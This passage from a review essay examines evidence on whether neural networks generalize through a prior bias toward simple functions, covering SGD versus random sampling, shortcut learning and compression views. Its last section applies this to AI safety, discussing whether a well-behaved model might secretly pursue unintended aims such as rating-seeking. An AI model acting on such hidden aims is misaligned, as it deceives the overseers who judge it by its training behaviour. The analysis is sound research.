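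Peleg and Hein reached the opposite result in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). Among networks with zero training error, those trained with SGD generalized better than those found by random sampling. Peleg and Hein attribute the earlier finding to the way Chiang and colleagues initialized the networks and normalized the loss. Their own experiments used two classes and at most 32 training examples, because the number of tries that random sampling needs rises steeply with each added example. A random function matches 32 yes-or-no labels about once in four billion tries.

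Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, also found evidence against random sampling. They studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network that theorists often use, and proved that Guess and Check generalizes worse as the model gets wider and that gradient descent can beat it. The group's Gaussian process calculations apply to wide networks, so the result counts somewhat against them. But matrix factorization is very different from image classification, and Alexander and colleagues conclude that whether networks need gradient descent to generalize may have no simple answer.

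Yang and colleagues (2026) found support for random sampling with much larger training sets. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space gives each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, most weight settings with low training loss performed as well as or better on new data than those found by carefully optimized SGD, although in one example this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

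Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, and tested the range in between. They used small convolutional networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so the volume of a region is a count of weight settings. The smallest network has about 76,000 weights, and so about 2^76,000 settings. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many settings give each pair of training and test accuracies. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and accepts or rejects each move to steer away from accuracies it has visited often. Each visit raises the estimated count for that pair of accuracies. When the visits are spread evenly, the estimates are close to the true proportions.

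They ran this for three architectures on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 30, 300 and 600 training images. They then compared the test accuracy of gradient descent with the most common test accuracy among settings that fitted every training image. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew.

The 2021 study by Mingard and colleagues also supports this, since the correlation between SGD and the Gaussian process grew stronger as they raised the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Some of this would happen whatever the cause of generalization, because any bias has less effect on what a network learns when there are more data. The small-data results still count against a general claim that SGD samples from the posterior, because gradient descent seems to add a useful bias that random sampling lacks when there are only a few dozen examples.

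They weaken the first-order claim less, because it requires only that random sampling do far better than picking a matching function blindly, even if it does worse than SGD. Pakman and colleagues describe the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, which they treat as more basic.

### Feature learning

In the infinite-width limit that the group uses, a network cannot learn features. When a finite network trains, it can change how similar a layer's responses to two inputs are, so that it comes to treat two photographs of cats as alike. In the infinite limit, the random initial weights fix these similarities, and training only changes how the network combines the features it already has. A critic can therefore argue that the Gaussian process leaves out what makes deep learning work.

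In the review file, Louis and his co-authors answer with measurements from a separate paper on feature learning that they were preparing. They split the output of a network's final layer into independent components, with at most one for each unit in the layer. After training on a task with C classes, many networks used only C components, while others used more than C but not all of them. An infinitely wide network uses all of them. Louis and his co-authors report that infinitely wide networks typically generalize slightly less well than the other two kinds, but that all three generalize reasonably well. They conclude that feature learning is a second-order effect.

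The reply is sound if the gap is small, but the size of the gap is an empirical question and may depend on the task, as the group's own concession about large datasets suggests. If fixed features did much worse on some large problem, the difference there would be hard to call a refinement. The measurements also show that training reduces a network to a few components, which is itself a kind of simplification. The *Supplementary Information* cites work that links more feature learning to simpler functions and better generalization. Part of the preference for simplicity in networks that learn features may therefore come from training, and a study of untrained networks would miss that part.

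### Does kernel theory already answer the question?

Reviewer 4's doubt about the first-order question also concerned the infinite limit, where a network is equivalent to a kernel method and theorists can calculate its error. They break the kernel down into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the kernel favours it. The error is low when a few eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues are enough to build the target, a condition called task-model alignment.

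Louis and his co-authors agreed in the review file that this theory addresses the first-order question, and said they had contributed to it. But they wrote that in some settings they could calculate the error from the eigenvalues and still not understand why it was large or small. They argued that explaining this requires looking at all the functions the network could have learned but did not. Counting functions by complexity makes this possible for yes-or-no problems. They had tried to do the same for continuous functions, which most kernel theory deals with, but had not succeeded.

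This reply understates how much kernel theory can explain about where the bias comes from. Yang and Salman, for example, derive the bias towards low degree from the architecture and the weight scale. Their calculation also distinguishes XNOR from copying a single bit, which Lempel-Ziv complexity does not. The group adds a comparison between the strength of the bias and the number of competing functions, which shows how much bias is enough. Neither approach explains why networks are biased towards the targets that people care about.

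## Does a preference for simplicity help?

Even if networks favour simple functions, this helps only when a simple function is the right one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue that the preference can be strong enough to make networks unreliable. They cite the 2019 paper from Louis's group among the works that credit simplicity for good generalization, and object that such works leave "simple" vague and do not explain why trained networks break down so easily. The 2019 paper used several explicit complexity measures, so the first objection does not apply to it, but the second does.

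### When two features predict the label

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several features each predict the label. They call a feature simple if a decision boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes using that feature alone. Their linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates them. In a 5-slab feature, the two classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Most of these datasets have 50 features, one of them simpler than the other 49.

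The image version places a handwritten MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every image in one class shows a zero and a car, and every image in the other shows a one and a truck. A network could learn to use the digit, the vehicle or both. GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy on the photographs alone, so the vehicle is enough to classify most images.

To find out which half of each image a trained network used, the researchers scrambled one half at a time. They replaced the digit in each test image with one drawn at random from the whole dataset, so that it carried no information about the label, and left the photograph alone. Then they did the reverse. The table gives the results as AUC, which measures how well a network ranks one class above the other. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

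| Simple feature | Complex features | AUC, simple feature scrambled | AUC, complex features scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | CIFAR-10 vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 49 5-slab features | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab | 49 7-slab features | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Scrambling the simple feature reduced every network to chance, but scrambling all the complex ones had no effect. The networks stayed just as confident when the vehicle contradicted the digit. Even a network 2,000 units wide used only the linear feature when the data also contained 249 complex ones. But when the data lacked the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones and classified perfectly.

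Such a network does very well on new data of the same kind but fails completely once the simple feature no longer predicts the label. Shah and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells swans from bears by colour, which would misclassify a polar bear. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Relying on one simple feature also makes networks easy to attack. Shah and colleagues computed a single small change that, when added to any of the digit-and-vehicle images, made a network misclassify it, and 99.3 per cent of this change fell on the digit. If the network had used many features, an attacker would have had to alter many of them at once.

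How far this extends to ordinary data is less certain. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that one can always construct a dataset on which a learner biased towards simplicity fails. Another thought the paper overclaimed in saying that the bias "explains" known failures of real networks. The authors only conjecture that their findings hold more widely.

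### Two meanings of simplicity bias

Shah and colleagues use "simplicity bias" to mean the tendency of training methods such as SGD to find simple models, and they test which features a trained network relies on. Louis and his co-authors use the term for a property of the untrained network, and they measure the complexity of whole functions.

The difference matters for the digit-and-vehicle images. In the group's framework, a function is a list of answers on the training and test images. As long as every zero comes with a car, a network that reads the digit perfectly gives the same list as one that identifies the vehicle perfectly. The two count as the same function, so P(f) cannot be higher for one than the other. They become different functions only if the list includes images that break this pairing. One could define a prior over that longer list, but the group's guarantee on the error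 would not cover the new images. It assumes that training and test data come from the same source.

Training also seems to contribute to what Shah and colleagues observed. They took a network that already classified perfectly using 7-slab features, blended its weights with random ones, and trained the blend on data that also contained a linear feature. When at least half the blend was random, the trained network relied only on the linear feature. With no random weights, the network kept using the slabs but also began to use the linear feature. So the initial weights affect which feature a network uses, and training can move it away from a complex feature it has partly learned.

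### Is the harm a second-order effect?

In the *Supplementary Information* to their 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues accept that networks may be too biased towards simplicity and may miss complex aspects of the data. They add shortcut learning as another possible harm of the bias, but regard these as mainly second-order effects. In the main text, they cite Shah's work for the point that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find. The 2023 preprint called this a "loss of versatility".

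The reply protects the first-order claim, which concerns new data of the same kind as the training data. Shah's networks did very well on such data. But their accuracy fell from near-perfect to chance when the data changed, and "second-order" is an odd description of that fall. A bias towards simple functions does not guarantee that a network will stay accurate under such a change. The remark that complex functions are hard to find also does not fit the experiments, because networks learned those functions easily once the simple feature was gone.

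Shah and colleagues also found that a preference for simplicity can reduce accuracy on unchanged data. They made the linear feature noisy, so that it could predict at most 95 per cent of the labels, and added 49 seven-slab features that each predicted every label. After they tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, the best networks still relied on the noisy feature and scored 94 to 95 per cent on new data. By the group's definition, this loss is second-order, since guessing would score 50 per cent.

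The same result is harder to reconcile with a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. The networks fitted at least 98 per cent of the 40,000 training labels, so they must have memorized many of the examples that the noisy feature gets wrong. That feature carries no information about the label for a tenth of the examples, so a description of the training labels based on it needs about one extra bit for each of those 4,000. A rule based on a single 7-slab feature needs only five more thresholds than the linear rule and has no exceptions, which makes it by far the shorter description, but training did not find it. Either the prior does not favour short descriptions on data like these, or SGD did not follow the prior. The network's difficulty with the short pattern 1001... raised a similar doubt about the prior.

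### Where the bias helps and where it hurts

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which a weaker bias would improve performance. They varied the bias by changing the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function's shape to reduce the error on held-out data. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

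On four standard image classification datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search improved very little on ReLU. It arrived at a smooth variant that practitioners already use when it started from ReLU, and at wave-shaped functions that did about as well when it started from a flat line. ReLU's bias is therefore close to the best for these tasks.

Elsewhere the search found better functions, and the gains generally came with more complex solutions:

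- When the network had to output the class of an image as a number, learned activations clearly beat ReLU on the same images.
- On 16 datasets of tabular data, such as credit records, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied from one dataset to another.
- In modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, networks with learned activations reached high test accuracy about ten times faster.
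- On images that combined MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, a ReLU network used only the digits. An activation function tuned for the photographs shifted it towards them, although with long enough training it came to rely mainly on the digits again.

These results support Louis's view of where the bias comes from. Teney and colleagues randomly perturbed the weights of trained networks and found that complex functions were much more common around the solutions of their best tabular model than around those of a ReLU network. They conclude that the bias comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of SGD. However, the experiments do not isolate the prior, because a new activation function also changes how the network trains. The results count against a general claim that networks have the right amount of bias for real data, though Teney and colleagues still consider the bias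 very effective on average.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain why the same bias can help or hurt. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, a rule and whatever corrections the rule needs:

total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs half an extra bit per label, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and needs no extra bits. The better rule gives the shorter total description, L + ND, only when there are more than 2,000 examples.

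The group's approximate posterior has the same structure. If P(f) is 2^(−K), the negative logarithm of a function's weight after m examples is K + m × log2(1/(1−ε)). The first term is a fixed penalty for complexity, and the second is a penalty for errors that grows with the number of examples. A learner with Louis's prior would therefore also stop favoring a simple but imperfect rule once it had enough examples.

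Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST digits that a network had to sort by size. They added a colour that partly predicted the label, and watermarks that predicted it well but came in many patterns. Networks used the colour when the training set was small and the digit's shape when it was larger. In the experiment with watermarks, networks used the shape with intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with more. Simplicity bias thus encouraged one shortcut and delayed another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

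But their measure of simplicity depends on the learner. They estimated L by training networks on each feature separately and adding up the excess error before the network had learned it, so a feature counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. This is a reasonable way to predict when a network will switch, but it cannot show whether a feature is easy to learn because of the prior or because of training. It also does not show whether features learned from few examples have short descriptions in Kolmogorov's sense.

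### Are real data simple?

No bias can help on every task. Suppose a network is trained on 64 of the 128 inputs in the seven-bit problem. Of all the functions that match the training data, half give 0 on any particular unseen input and half give 1, so either prediction is right for half of them. Averaged over all possible targets, every learner has an error of 50 per cent on unseen inputs, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. A network that does better than chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on some others, as the σ_w = 1 network did on five-bit parity.

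The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a related objection to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. According to Mingard and colleagues, he argued that if two models fit the training data equally well, there is no reason in advance to expect the simpler one to predict better. He gave many examples in which the more complex model predicts better. He accepted a weaker version of the razor, which is to prefer the simpler of two models that predict equally well because it is easier to understand or needs less computation.

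Mingard and colleagues largely concede the point. They add that a well-known theorem often cited in support of Occam's razor depends on the number of candidate functions, not on how simple they are. For example, knowing that exactly 32 of the 128 answers are ones cuts the number of possible functions by a factor of more than 200 million, though many of those left are still complex. Always answering 0 is then right three times out of four. They argue that limiting complexity is a natural and very efficient way to shrink the set, since lowering the limit by one bit halves the number of candidates. Justifying the limit still requires knowing something about the data.

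The evidence Louis and his colleagues give that image data are simple includes a measurement of dimension. In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019), Spigler, Geiger and Wyart took random subsets of a dataset and measured the typical distance between neighbouring images. This distance shrinks as the subset grows, but more slowly in higher dimensions, because halving it in d dimensions takes about 2^d times as many points. The measured rates correspond to about 15 dimensions for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 numbers.

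These figures describe the images, not the labels. With random labels, the MNIST digits would still have dimension 15, but the function to learn would be extremely complex. The prior P(f) is a probability over labellings, so a low dimension alone does not show that the prior favours the right one. Low dimension does make learning easier when similar images usually have the same label, because a new image then has closer neighbours. This tendency of similar images to share a label is a kind of smoothness, and a smooth function need not be the one with the shortest description.

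Mingard and colleagues also mention that researchers can often delete more than 90 per cent of a trained network's parameters without losing accuracy, and that networks learn simple aspects of the data first. This evidence involves the labels, but it comes from trained networks, which would probably look simple if they were biased towards simple solutions. A better test is P(S), the probability that a random network fits the training labels. It depends on both images and labels and needs no complexity measure. The group reports that error bounds calculated from P(S) follow the actual errors as the architecture and the complexity of the data vary. This is good evidence that the prior suits some real datasets better than others, but it does not establish that short descriptions are the reason.

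### Use in AI safety debates

AI safety researchers face a similar problem when a model behaves well throughout training. The model may have acquired the intended aim, such as answering honestly. It may instead have learned to give whatever answers earn high ratings, or it may behave well because doing so serves some other aim. If each possibility leads to the same behaviour in training, researchers cannot tell from the training data which is true. Some argue that the model probably has an unintended aim, because unintended aims greatly outnumber intended ones. Others appeal to simplicity, arguing either that a crude aim is more likely because it takes less to specify, or that honesty is more likely because it needs no hidden reasoning.

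Louis's results are a good reason to reject arguments that only count possibilities, since networks often find functions that predict well even when vastly more functions fit the data but predict badly. Any argument about a model's likely aims has to consider how probable each possibility is, as well as how many there are.

The results do not show which aim is more probable. Two models that give the same answers on every training and test input count as the same function even if their aims differ, as with the digit reader and the vehicle reader. The length of an aim's description in English also does not show how often random weights produce the corresponding behaviour. The group's prior describes random weights, but further training of a language model usually starts from a pretrained network. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex solutions easier to reach, so it could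 change which behaviour is simplest for the model to acquire. To apply Louis's results, researchers would need to estimate how probable each behaviour is when training starts from the pretrained network, using inputs where the behaviours differ.
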